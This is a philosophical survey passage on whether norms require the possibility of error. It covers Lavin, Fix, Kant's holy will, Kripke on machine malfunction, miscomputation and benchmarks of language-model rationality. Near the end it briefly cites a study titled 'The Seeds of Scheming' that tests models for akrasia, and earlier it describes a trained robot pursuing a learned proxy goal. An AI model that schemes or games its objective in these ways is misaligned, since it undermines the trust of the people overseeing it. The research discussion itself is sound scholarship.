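So if perfect rational agency is possible, both imperatival interpretations are false. Lavin defends the third premise by supposing that the woman, just as she is, would go wrong in some situation that she has avoided only by luck. In that case, it is also luck that she doesn't go wrong.

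The argument is intuitively strong. It would be strange if a mother lost her duty to feed her baby once she became incapable of neglecting the baby. A defender of the weak interpretation can reply that no real mother reaches that point, since even a devoted one could fall ill or misread a formula label. But her duty would then depend on the possibility of such mishaps, which have little to do with why she ought to feed the baby.

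### Walking and tripping

Fix agrees with Lavin that following a principle and violating it are not on a par, but denies that this counts against the imperatival approach. Fix first distinguishes capacities from vulnerabilities. Walking is a capacity, something a person does and can do well or badly. A person can also explode if a bomb goes off nearby, but this is a vulnerability, since it happens to her and there is no such thing as doing it well.

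The nature of a capacity sets the standard for exercising it correctly. When someone is given 36 and 18, the answer 54 is correct if she is adding and incorrect if she is dividing. She needs no further rule requiring her to add correctly, because the principle that describes adding also determines what counts as adding correctly.

Anyone who can walk can trip, while a rock or a goldfish can do neither. But tripping is an interference with walking, not a second skill that people acquire along with it. We therefore need to mention walking to explain tripping, much as the ancients had to mention health to define disease. Burping would be an imperfection in a song but not in a walk, because it doesn't interfere with walking. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the same point about spelling. Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but misspelling is "not another competence but a liability". Kant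 likewise called the freedom to follow reason's law an ability and the possibility of deviating from it an inability.

In Fix's terms, success is something an agent can *do*, and error is something that can *happen* as she acts. This answers Lavin's first argument, because if the capacity to act is a capacity to comply with the principle, the agent's commitment to it is intact and she has no rival activity to choose. Fix thinks Korsgaard should accept this account, since in her main examples of irrationality, depression, terror or the prospect of pain stops people from doing what they have reason to do.

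Fix then revises the error condition so that a principle is a norm for an agent only if a *basic* practical error with respect to it can happen in the agent's action. A basic error is one that doesn't result from a failure of some other capacity, such as reasoning about the facts. In J. L. Austin's example, a soldier hears the order "Right turn" and turns left. He is paying attention and knows his right from his left, but he makes a simple mistake.

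This seems to bring back the problem of perfect rationality, because a perfect agent would presumably never turn the wrong way. Fix answers by distinguishing internal from external imperfections. A false step that expresses a defect in the walker's skill is an internal imperfection, while a tornado that ends her walk is an external one. A perfect agent has no internal imperfections, but external ones can still make her fail. She might build a sandcastle farther up the beach than the sea has ever reached, and lose it before it is finished to an enormous wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano. So she can still err, and the third premise is false. Her success depends on outside conditions, but that doesn't make it an accident, just as people don't breathe by accident even though breathing depends on oxygen.

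Fix's answer to the first argument is convincing, but the answer to the second is less so. The builder failed to finish her castle, but she may not have violated a principle of reason. The man under Russell and Norvig's falling cargo door failed too, though his decision to cross the street was rational. Fix's reply works for the principle "take sufficient means to your end", because nothing the builder did was sufficient. It doesn't work for a principle like "choose the action with the highest expected utility given what you know". The wave cannot make her violate that principle, and if she is perfect, nothing within her can either, so Lavin's objection still stands for principles of this kind.

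Deliberate wrongdoing, such as stealing on purpose, doesn't seem to be a slip. Fix also sets it aside, on the ground that any account of it presupposes an account of simpler errors.

### Breaking a rule and leaving the game

The philosopher G. A. Cohen used the example of an ideal Mafioso to raise the problem of deliberate wrongdoing against Korsgaard. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, resists impulses that conflict with it, and endorses it when he reflects, so he seems to govern himself as fully as anyone does. Korsgaard replied that his obligations to the code are real, but that he would give the code up if he reflected far enough, because he would see that the authority of those obligations comes from the value of his own humanity. Pauer-Studer finds this unsatisfactory because whether morality binds the Mafioso can't depend on how much he happens to reflect.

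Pauer-Studer's solution is to distinguish two roles a rule can have. A *regulative* rule guides people taking part in a practice, and someone can break it while still taking part. A *constitutive* rule makes the practice what it is, and nobody can reject it outright and still take part. In chess, the same rules have both roles. If a player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and the game goes on. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually decide she has stopped playing chess.

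Pauer-Studer also sees morality as a practice, in which people make claims on one another and owe one another reasons that all of them could accept. A man who lies to get out of a dinner breaks one of its regulative rules but remains a moral agent. Someone who rejects the whole practice may lose his identity as a *moral* agent, but he is still an agent. The Mafioso can therefore plan and choose perfectly well even though his aims are terrible. This description of him is more believable than the claim that his actions are defective as actions.

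Pauer-Studer acknowledges that this solution means giving up Korsgaard's hope of showing that anyone who acts at all is already committed to morality. Instead, it offers people reasons to join the practice, mainly that they are vulnerable to others and need principles that oblige others to respect them.

The solution is harder to apply to the standards of reason in general, because a rational agent cannot quit reasoning as a chess player can quit a game. But the distinction between breaking a rule and rejecting it still helps. Korsgaard holds that a mind that rejected modus ponens altogether would be only a jumble of unrelated beliefs. A single bad inference does not have that effect. So a thinker can occasionally violate a principle that is part of what makes it a thinker.

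### Resentment

The error condition may have a different justification, at least in ethics. According to one proposal, it rests on what P. F. Strawson called the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt. On this view, neither Wittgenstein's remarks about rules nor the moral importance of being able to do otherwise can support the condition.

We resent a neighbour who reads our letters because we expect him not to. If a moral theory implied that nobody could fail to meet such expectations, resentment would never be appropriate. This gives us grounds to reject the theory, provided we have good reason to keep holding one another to account. The argument may also extend to reasoning, where criticism takes the place of blame. Telling a colleague that he has ignored the evidence makes sense only if he was able to ignore it.

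If this is correct, then to decide whether the error condition applies to a robot, we have to ask both how it might malfunction and whether anyone has reason to hold it to account. People do shout at their vacuum cleaners, but few of them believe, once they have calmed down, that the machine is accountable for what it did.

### The holy will

Kant's *holy will* is a test case for the imperatival interpretations because it belongs to a being that cannot err. Human desires can conflict with what reason requires, so we experience its requirements as constraints, which Kant calls imperatives. A holy will, such as God's, has no such desires and necessarily wills what is good. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that no imperatives apply to it and that the word "ought" is out of place. But he also says that a perfectly good will is subject to the same objective laws as ours.

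On the logical interpretation, both of Kant's claims can be true. Lying would violate the moral law, so that law can be a norm for God even though God cannot lie. On the imperatival interpretations, the law cannot be a norm for God and would only describe what he does, as the law of gravity describes how fruit falls. Korsgaard accepts something close to this. She holds that we can think of a will, even a perfectly rational one, as guided by reason only if we think of it as capable of resisting reason.

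The comparison with fruit is hard to accept, however. A holy will refrains from lying because lying is wrong, whereas fruit falls without recognising any reason to fall. Perhaps a norm differs from a law of nature in how it explains what an agent does, and the possibility of deviation is only a common sign of that difference. Someone who takes this view can give up the imperatival interpretations and still hold that reason guides the holy will.

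Fix avoids the question by treating infinite beings as a separate subject. A being that knew and controlled everything could not develop or lose a skill, and nothing could interfere with what it did, so it would have no capacities in Fix's sense. If we can understand divine agency at all, we don't do so by extending our understanding of human action. This position is consistent, but it means the holy will cannot count for or against Fix's account.

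### A machine that never fails

A robot that has cleaned a landing every day for ten years without falling downstairs still meets the error condition if it *could* have fallen. A perfect record therefore creates no difficulty on any interpretation of the condition, which is a problem only for machines that cannot go wrong.

Suppose engineers prove that the robot's program never selects a move it has calculated will take the robot over the edge. The robot can still misjudge a distance. Whether the stair rule could be a norm for the robot then depends on which interpretation we adopt.

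| Interpretation | What must be possible | Could the rule be a norm for this robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Some kind of action would violate the rule | Yes |
| Weak imperatival | The robot violates it for any reason | Yes, because it can misjudge a distance |
| Strong imperatival | The robot violates it through a genuinely practical error | No, if the proof also covers everything between the decision and the wheels |
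| Fix's version | A basic practical error happens in the robot's action | No, because the robot is not an organism |

A proof about a program cannot make a robot a holy will, because the program runs on hardware that can break. A stray electrical charge could change the command "stop" to "go" on its way to the motors, which is a little like the soldier's turning left. If such a fault counts as a practical error, the robot meets the strong condition.

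The strong interpretation implies, oddly, that if a robot were otherwise a rational agent, making it unable to commit practical errors would exempt it from the standards of reason, and adding a random fault that sent it over the edge one evening in a thousand would make those standards apply again. But a random fault doesn't give a machine any new ability to respond to reasons. On Fix's account, an error is a failure in the exercise of a capacity, so something must have the capacity before it can err. The possible-error test therefore cannot replace the capacity test, because we have to know what a machine is able to do before we can tell whether its fall was a mistake.

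Fix holds that a robot's fall is never a mistake, because only organisms can be active and have capacities. Fix supports this claim only with examples: an animal is sometimes active, as when it walks, while a rock never is. These examples show that rocks have no capacities, but a robot vacuum cleaner differs from a rock in many of the relevant ways. Fix's test for a capacity is whether an organism can develop or exercise it well or badly. Some of the robot's routes are better than others, and they improve as it learns the floor plan, so its route-finding would seem to fail the test only because Fix words it for organisms.

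A defender of the restriction could say that the manufacturer sets the standard for the robot's routes, whereas the standard for walking comes from the nature of walking. But by Fix's own account, the standard for adding comes from the nature of adding, and it is presumably the same whatever does the adding. If a pocket calculator gives 53 as the sum of 36 and 18, that answer is wrong, and it would still be wrong if the manufacturer changed the manual. It remains uncertain whether the mistake belongs to the calculator or to the people who built it.

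## Can a program make a mistake of its own?

If a pocket calculator gives 53 as the sum of 36 and 18, many people would blame its makers. They say a program only does what somebody programmed it to do. Ada Lovelace similarly wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, if the programmer ordered the wrong answer, the mistake is the programmer's. If a part has failed, the wrong answer is a breakdown, like a flat tyre, and not a mistake.

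### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) lists "make mistakes" among the things that people claim no machine will ever do. He thinks the claim confuses two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical objects with no physical parts, so by definition they cannot make errors of functioning. An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine's output means something false. A machine that works as designed could repeatedly type "0 = 1". It could also generalize from past cases, and any method of doing so will sometimes lead to false conclusions.

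Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has found the hall door shut on each of the last thirty evenings. It predicts that the door will be shut tonight and plans a longer route through the kitchen, but the door is open. No part has failed. The engineers chose the method that produced this prediction, but they did not choose the prediction itself. Turing thinks people overlook this difference because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

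But a false conclusion can still be reasonable. The robot's prediction was reasonable because thirty evenings are good evidence, and the man killed by the cargo door was also reasonable when he decided to cross the street. By contrast, the robot that blames the plug whenever charging fails follows a fallacious rule. Turing's distinction shows that a machine in working order can produce falsehoods, but not that it can reason badly or that the bad reasoning would be its own.

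Turing also considers a machine playing his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. The machine's accuracy at arithmetic might give it away, so he suggests programming it to make mistakes on purpose. If it answers 53 when the interrogator asks for 36 + 18, the answer is false as arithmetic but correct as a move in the game. We therefore have to know what a machine is supposed to do before we can say it has gone wrong.

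### Kripke on malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that we cannot discover this by examining the machine alone. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of a lecture that Kripke gave in 1984. It grew out of a puzzle about what people mean by "plus", which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains using an invented function called quus:

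x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose an adding machine has only ever received numbers below 57. All its answers, including 54 for 36 and 18, fit both addition and quus. Then someone enters 68 and 57, and it displays 5. The machine has malfunctioned if it is supposed to add, but it is working correctly if it is supposed to compute quus.

A tester could have tried 68 and 57 in advance, but she can't try every pair of numbers. Burgess describes "nultiplication", which gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter a number that large, so we can't tell from a machine's answers whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

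Kripke concludes that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program that we take it to be running, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like weight. Every real machine has a limited memory and eventually breaks down, so the most we can say of a machine that multiplies is something like "it would give the product of any two numbers as long as it didn't malfunction." But "malfunction" means failing to do what the machine is supposed to do, so we can't use this definition to find out what the machine is supposed to do.

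This rarely matters in practice, because we usually know who designed a machine and why. It would matter for a machine that, as Kripke put it, just fell from the sky. Brains are in the same position unless a god designed them and we know what that god intended. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states relate to the brain roughly as a program's states relate to a computer. If his argument works, facts about programs alone can't explain why a person's wrong answer is a mistake in multiplication.

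One reply is that a machine computes the simplest function that its answers approximate, which favours multiplication over nultiplication. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpretation. The simplest function can also be the wrong one. Suppose a shop programs its till to charge every thousandth customer nothing. Addition is simpler and fits nearly all of the till's answers, but the till is working as the shop intended when it charges nothing.

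Followers of the philosopher David Lewis reply that some functions are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone thinks. Burgess finds this hard to believe. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of computing a function can avoid the problem without circularity. Even if one of these replies succeeds, it establishes only which function a machine computes, and as the till example shows, we also need to know what somebody wanted it to compute.

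### One wrong answer, four causes

Philosophers call it *miscomputation* when a computing system fails to compute what it is supposed to. Suppose an office machine can add and divide. Someone who wants the sum of 36 and 18 enters both numbers and gets 2. The machine has presumably divided, and there are at least four possible causes.

| Cause | What the answer violates | What the answer conforms to |
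|---|---|---|
| A worn switch sends the numbers to the dividing circuit | The program, the specification and the user's purpose | Only the machine's present physical state |
| The programmer typed a division sign in the adding routine | The specification and the user's purpose | The program |
| The specification wrongly assigns division to the key marked + | The user's purpose | The program and the specification |
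| The user pressed ÷ and thought she had pressed + | The user's purpose | The program and the specification, which are both correct |

The display is the same in all four cases, but depending on the cause, the office needs a new switch, a corrected line of code, a new specification or a more careful user. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify errors by the level of a system's design and implementation at which they arise. They conclude that what philosophers normally call a malfunction is only one type of miscomputation.

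The mistyped program is a mistake, although it has not stopped working. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artefact doesn't or can't do what it is supposed to do, from *misfunction*, in which it may do its job but occasionally has unwanted effects. They argue that software, as a type rather than a particular copy, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A well-designed switch can still wear out, whereas the mistyped adding routine will divide on every working machine in the office because it instructs them to divide.

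The user's purpose is also an unreliable guide to what a machine should compute. Babbage recalled that people had twice asked him whether his engine would give the right answers if they put in the wrong figures. The woman who presses ÷ by mistake needs a sum, but that hardly means the machine should add. Two people may also want different things from the same machine. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which user gets to stipulate what a computer is computing, and leaves the question open.

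### Is there any such thing as miscomputation?

None of the purposes in the table belongs to the machine. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that the machine therefore never computes wrongly. Bad programs, wrong specifications and wrong keystrokes are people's mistakes. A machine that catches fire or loses power isn't computing at all, so it isn't computing wrongly.

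The worn switch is harder to dismiss, because the machine keeps computing. Dewhurst's example is a logic gate that gives a high output when the sum of its two input voltages exceeds a threshold. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts. With a threshold of 8 volts, both inputs must be at 5 volts, so the gate computes AND. If the threshold drifts to 3 volts, one input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has a physical fault but denies that it is miscomputing, since it follows the rule set by its current structure.

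But nothing could break the rule "respond as your present structure makes you respond". By the error condition, it is therefore not a norm for the gate, and following it doesn't make the gate's response correct. Dewhurst's argument actually supports Kripke's conclusion that a machine's physical structure alone doesn't determine what it ought to compute.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, accepts that conclusion but argues that what a system *should* compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. On his account, the system's internal organisation determines what it actually computes, and it miscomputes when the two differ. The damaged gate miscomputes because it computes OR and should compute AND. If two people intend a device to compute different functions, it can miscompute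 relative to one person's intention but not the other's. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

Tucker applies the same account to brains. If part of an animal's brain has to compute a certain function for the animal to survive, and damage makes it compute another one, that part is miscomputing by a standard that comes from evolution. The objection that a standard from an outside source can never be a system's own would therefore apply to animals as well as machines. Burgess doubts that evolution supplies standards at all. In his view, a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood, but not that pumping blood is what they are for.

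### Standards of the machine's own

Suppose engineers add a checking routine to the office machine. After each addition, it subtracts the second number from the answer and compares the result with the first number. If the worn switch has made the machine divide, the check gives 2 − 18 = −16 instead of 36, and the machine discards its answer. It also discards the answer if the programmer mistyped the adding routine. But if the user pressed ÷, the machine checks the answer as a division, gets 2 × 18 = 36 and keeps it. A machine built to the wrong specification also keeps the answer, because its specification requires division.

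This is a simple version of the openness to correction that Broome requires of a reasoner. The origin of a standard, like the origin of hunger, doesn't settle whose it is, so a standard can be a machine's own even if an engineer installed it. How the system uses the standard is a better test. The standard is the system's own, at least to some degree, if the system compares its results with it and changes them when they fall short. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it compares one quantity with one setting and has one response. A machine that can also detect and correct faults in its methods qualifies to a much greater degree.

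Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. A machine trained in this way may acquire standards that nobody designed. Suppose engineers train a vacuum cleaner by rewarding it for the dust it collects in several test houses, where the dustiest floors happen to be dark. They put it in a house with clean dark tiles and dusty pale carpets, and it spends the whole evening on the tiles. It has failed by the engineers' standard, but whether it has failed by its own depends on whether it learned to seek dust or dark floors.

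The robot may have learned only to steer towards dark surfaces. "Cover the dark floors" would then describe its movements without being a standard for them, just as the law of gravity describes how fruit falls. Alternatively, the robot may keep a record of the dark areas it has covered and go back when a wheel slips and it misses a strip. In that case, covering dark floors is a standard the robot has acquired, which it meets when it cleans the tiles and falls short of when it misses a strip.

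The robot may instead track how much dust it collects and use darkness only as a clue to where the dust is. An almost empty dust container is then evidence that the clue is misleading in this house. If the robot has often dropped misleading clues before but stays on the tiles tonight, it has made a mistake by its own standard. Its owner could test for this by scattering dust on a pale carpet and seeing whether the robot changes its search after finding some.

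Kripke's problem is more pressing for trained machines than for machines that people design in detail. Engineers know what they rewarded, but they don't design the computation that training produces. Suppose a trained network adds numbers of up to six digits correctly and fails on longer ones. By the engineers' standard it is a faulty adder, but its record also fits a machine that perfectly computes some other function, one that matches addition only for short numbers. If the network checks its long sums by subtraction and corrects them, that is evidence that the network's own standard is also addition.

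A follower of Kripke could ask whether the check uses ordinary subtraction or some strange function that resembles it. But the same question arises when a person checks her sums. Burgess notes that you can ask him whether he is multiplying or nultiplying, but you can't ask a machine. We can now easily ask a language model, but we would still have to explain what makes the word "multiplying" in its answer mean multiplication, and the same is true of his answer. So unless we can say what fixes people's standards, the argument gives us no reason to deny that machines have standards of their own.

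### Could the machine have done otherwise?

Many programs are deterministic, meaning that the machine's state and input together determine its next step. If the robot reaches the right conclusion, it could not have reached the wrong one unless some part had failed. This seems to conflict with the error condition, which requires that error be possible.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) attributes free will to any system that is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from and has causal control over its actions. He argues in five steps that an agent can have alternatives even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

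1. When we explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, we assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them and picks one. Economists assume this about shoppers, for example.
2. What is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. At the level of circuits, a future is possible only if it is compatible with the exact state of the circuits. At the level of agency, it need only be compatible with a coarser description, such as the agent's beliefs, goals and situation.
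3. Many exact states can fit the same coarse description and lead to different actions. Several actions can then be possible at the level of agency when only one is possible at the level of circuits.
4. The alternatives that matter for free will are those at the level of agency.
5. So if we can best explain a system as an agent that chooses, it has alternatives even if its circuits are deterministic.

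Suppose the robot docks if its charge is below 20 per cent and otherwise keeps cleaning. An observer says that "the battery is low and the room is nearly finished". That description fits a robot at 19.9 per cent, which will dock, and one at 20.1 per cent, which will keep cleaning. Both actions are therefore possible relative to the observer's description, although the exact charge allows only one. The robot is far too simple for List to credit it with choice, but it shows how a deterministic process can look open at a higher level of description.

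List considers the objection that his account attributes free will to too many systems. A chess computer evaluates its legal moves and plays the one with the highest score, which sounds like choosing between options. One could say that even a thermostat chooses whether to turn on the heating. List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only when treating it as a chooser explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. We can describe the chess computer as a function that takes each position to the next, and the thermostat as a mechanical device. But we often can't explain what people do without referring to their choices, and the same may be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

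This reply works better for the thermostat than for the chess computer. Nobody could write out the full table of positions and moves, and List acknowledges that if we need the scoring function to define the table, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. Dennett used a chess computer to show how much calculation the intentional stance saves. If the stance's usefulness determined whether a computer has alternatives, the same computer might have them for an ordinary observer but not for someone who could calculate every step. List can answer that usefulness is only evidence of agency, but he then needs to give a fuller account of the capacities that the chess computer lacks.

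A sceptic could also say that the alternatives exist only because the description leaves out details. A tossed coin can land either way given a rough description of the toss, yet the coin doesn't choose. List can agree, because a coin isn't an agent. So the argument from levels can't show that a machine makes choices. It does show that deterministic circuits don't by themselves rule out choice, so they don't conflict with the error condition for any machine we have other reasons to regard as an agent.

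List's condition of causal control helps to decide whose mistake an error is. A mental state, or its equivalent in a machine, controls an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state but would have with it in similar circumstances. When the robot messages its owner about an unplugged dock, its stored belief about the plug can meet both conditions. When a worn switch makes the office machine divide, the switch explains the action, rather than anything the machine represents about the numbers. List attributes control to the whole running system rather than to the physical computer, just as we say that a person, rather than her brain, chooses.

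### Which errors satisfy the condition?

A machine meets the weak interpretation of the error condition if it could have a worn switch, and the logical interpretation requires even less. The demanding versions require the error to occur in the machine's own exercise of a capacity. A bug or a wrong specification is somebody else's error, although a machine that could detect it and failed to do so might add one of its own. A worn switch interferes with the machine at the hardware level, as a tornado interferes with a walk. The false prediction about the hall door violates no standard of reason.

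A better candidate is a robot that learns from its charging failures and normally uses its records of them to decide what to tell its owner. Dust caused nine of the last ten failures, but tonight the robot tells its owner that the plug is to blame, because the plug caused the most recent one. No part has failed, the robot is able to weigh its records properly, and it would withdraw the message if it checked them again. The mistake can still be the robot's own even if its programming or training gave recent events too much weight. People also give recent events too much weight because of their evolution and upbringing, and we still say that the resulting mistakes are theirs.

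That mistake is in the robot's reasoning about the facts, but the strong interpretation requires a practical error. The robot would make a practical error if it judged that docking was best but kept cleaning, with no damage to explain it. A simple program that always carries out the highest-scoring action can't do this without a fault. In a trained network, the processes that produce a judgment may differ from those that produce an action, so judgment and action can conflict even when the hardware works perfectly. Researchers have begun to measure such conflicts in language models.

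## What do the reasoning failures of language models show?

Suppose a user asks a language model how likely it is to rain in Boston tomorrow, and it answers 70 per cent. In a separate conversation, the user asks how likely it is to stay dry, and it answers 50 per cent. These answers are incoherent because they should add up to 100 per cent. Incoherence is the easiest failure of reason to measure in a machine, since a tester can detect it from the machine's answers alone, without knowing whether it rained.

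### Bets that lose whatever the weather

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this fact to test and train language models. He relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a *Dutch book* against it, which is a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The model in the example should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would then have spent $1.20 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out. It loses 20 cents in either case, or 10 cents for each dollar at stake. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest loss that a bettor could guarantee in this way:

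L(p) = max over b, min over ω, of Σ bᵢ × (1 if Eᵢ happens in ω, otherwise 0, minus p(Eᵢ))

Here p(Eᵢ) is the model's probability for the event Eᵢ, ω is a possible state of the world, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on the event (negative if he sells the model a ticket). The absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. The forecasts for Boston score 0.1, and any coherent set of forecasts scores 0.

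Andrews reviews other people's experiments. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that several families of models make systematically incoherent probability judgments. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation. Even models that reasoned at length before answering gave substantially inconsistent forecasts, and the models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

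Models have done better in some tests of choice. A shopper who picks basket A when she could afford basket B shows that she likes A at least as much. If she later picks B when A is cheaper, no stable preferences that favor more over less can explain both purchases. Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods at changing prices. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency, it averaged more than 0.997 in all four areas tested, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews expects a test with more goods and budgets to be harder to pass.

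Even a perfect score would leave much about a model's rationality unsettled, since the robot with the stuck battery gauge was also coherent. Andrews himself stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### The four axioms, tested

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. To test completeness, they presented each choice, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, twice, with the options in opposite orders. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it said the options were incomparable. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three and looked for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Some questions were moral, such as whether to tell a lie that saves someone's life.

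Across families and sizes, models satisfied the conditions more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues think the other models violate the conditions so often that economists have no good reason to treat their choices as expressing stable preferences.

They then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on. When choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, it nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff. The four conditions don't require this, since a cautious agent that always preferred a safe $40 to an even chance of $100 could satisfy all of them. The model also strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance, as many people do. Standard expected-utility theory rules out this *ambiguity aversion*, but Andrews notes that some might want it in a system that faces real uncertainty.

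Some of the model's strangest reasoning violates no axiom. When Tak and colleagues asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote that it was an AI with no preferences and no way of receiving money. It went back and forth at length, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. The completeness test depends only on final answers, so the model passes as long as it also chooses the $30 when the order of the options is swapped.

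*STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic rationality for language models, takes expected-utility theory as its ideal and acknowledges that human subjects robustly violate some of the theory's predictions. So a violation can't by itself show that a machine differs in kind from a person.

### A single score for rationality

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tried to measure rationality more broadly. They gave 20 models from 2022 to 2024 a collection of tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups, and compared the results with published figures for people. They also tried several models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. These are some of the scores from cognitive science, where 1 is the most rational:

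| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card task, abstract rule | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card task, social rule | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

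The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the test-taker must work out how long it took to cover half. Many people think of 24 days first, but the answer is 47.

The card task is more revealing. In the social version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the four cards read beer, coke, 22 years old and 16 years old. To check the rule, the solver has to turn over the beer and the 16-year-old. The abstract version has the same logical form without the familiar setting. GPT-4o got a perfect score on the social version but 0.33 on the abstract one. Its success seems to reflect knowledge of how people enforce age limits more than a general grasp of if-then rules. People also do better on the social version, though they score lower than GPT-4o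 on both. The newer models show no gap between the two versions.

A total score is much harder to interpret. Several of the tests are questionnaires in which the model describes itself, for instance by rating how much it enjoys difficult thinking, and a model can claim to be reflective without reflecting on anything. The marking also depends on answers to disputed questions. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so Zhou and colleagues award marks for betrayal. In their tests of group behaviour, they award marks for cooperating when the game has no fixed end. Game theorists can defend both rules, but a model that always cooperates because it cares about the other player is marked as irrational in one part of the benchmark and rational in another.

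Models may also have been trained on these famous puzzles. To check this, Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three of the tests. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.882, and DeepSeek V2.5's fell from 0.647 to 0.588. GPT-4o was evidently not reproducing memorised answers word for word, though it could still have been recognising a familiar type of puzzle.

### Good values and bad answers

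If a model gives a poor answer, it may have been aiming at the wrong thing, or it may have aimed at the right thing and missed. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the second kind of failure separately. They define a model's *rational value risk* as

expected utility of the rational strategy − expected utility of the model's own strategy,

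where both strategies face the same questions and the same utility function scores their answers.

For mathematics and programming, Qian and He give a correct answer a utility of 1 and assume that the rational strategy is always correct. For conversation, they use a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for perfect rationality. A judge compares each answer with one that people had preferred, and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They sampled 64 answers to each question. With another DeepSeek model as judge, the stand-in averaged 0.713 on UltraFeedback, a set of conversational prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.492. The difference, 0.221, is Llama's rational value risk. With Llama as judge, it shrank to 0.119.

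Qian and He also prove a limit on how far such estimates can be off. With M questions, K answers to each and L verdicts on each answer, the error is at most

√(c/M) + √(c/MK) + √(c/MKL), where c = 2 log(6/δ),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 questions bring the first term down to about 0.10, while 64 answers to each make the second only 0.01. So it pays to ask more questions before sampling more answers. No number of verdicts will correct a biased judge.

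A gap appeared in every model and benchmark tested, and training a model on human values reduced it but did not remove it. The distinction is useful because a robot vacuum cleaner with exactly the performance measure its owner wants can still take a bad route.

However, "irrationality" is the wrong name for much of what Qian and He measure. On mathematics, rational value risk is the error rate, so a model that fails to prove a very hard theorem counts as irrational, and so would nearly everyone who has tried to prove it. Even the gap that Llama reports in its own work needn't be a failure of rationality. A critic who prefers Tolstoy's novels to his own isn't irrational for writing worse ones, since he may be unable to write better. Qian and He define the rational strategy as the best that any setting of the network's parameters could achieve, whereas Russell and Subramanian define bounded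 optimality by the best program that the actual machine can run. To show that a model is irrational, one would have to find cases in which it could have given the better answer with what it already had.

### Knowing and doing

*Akrasia*, or weakness of will, would be such a case. Someone who judges that she should stop drinking but still pours another glass already has the judgment she needs.

In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) tests language models for akrasia with 132 factual questions. A model first answers a plain question, such as "What is the capital of France?" It then answers a reworded version, a version that follows about 250 tokens of irrelevant text, and a version with a temptation. The temptation might be the remark that many people say London, a misleading multiple-choice option, or the question "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts only questions that the model got right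 the first time. The table gives the share that it then got right again, across four ways of sampling its answers.

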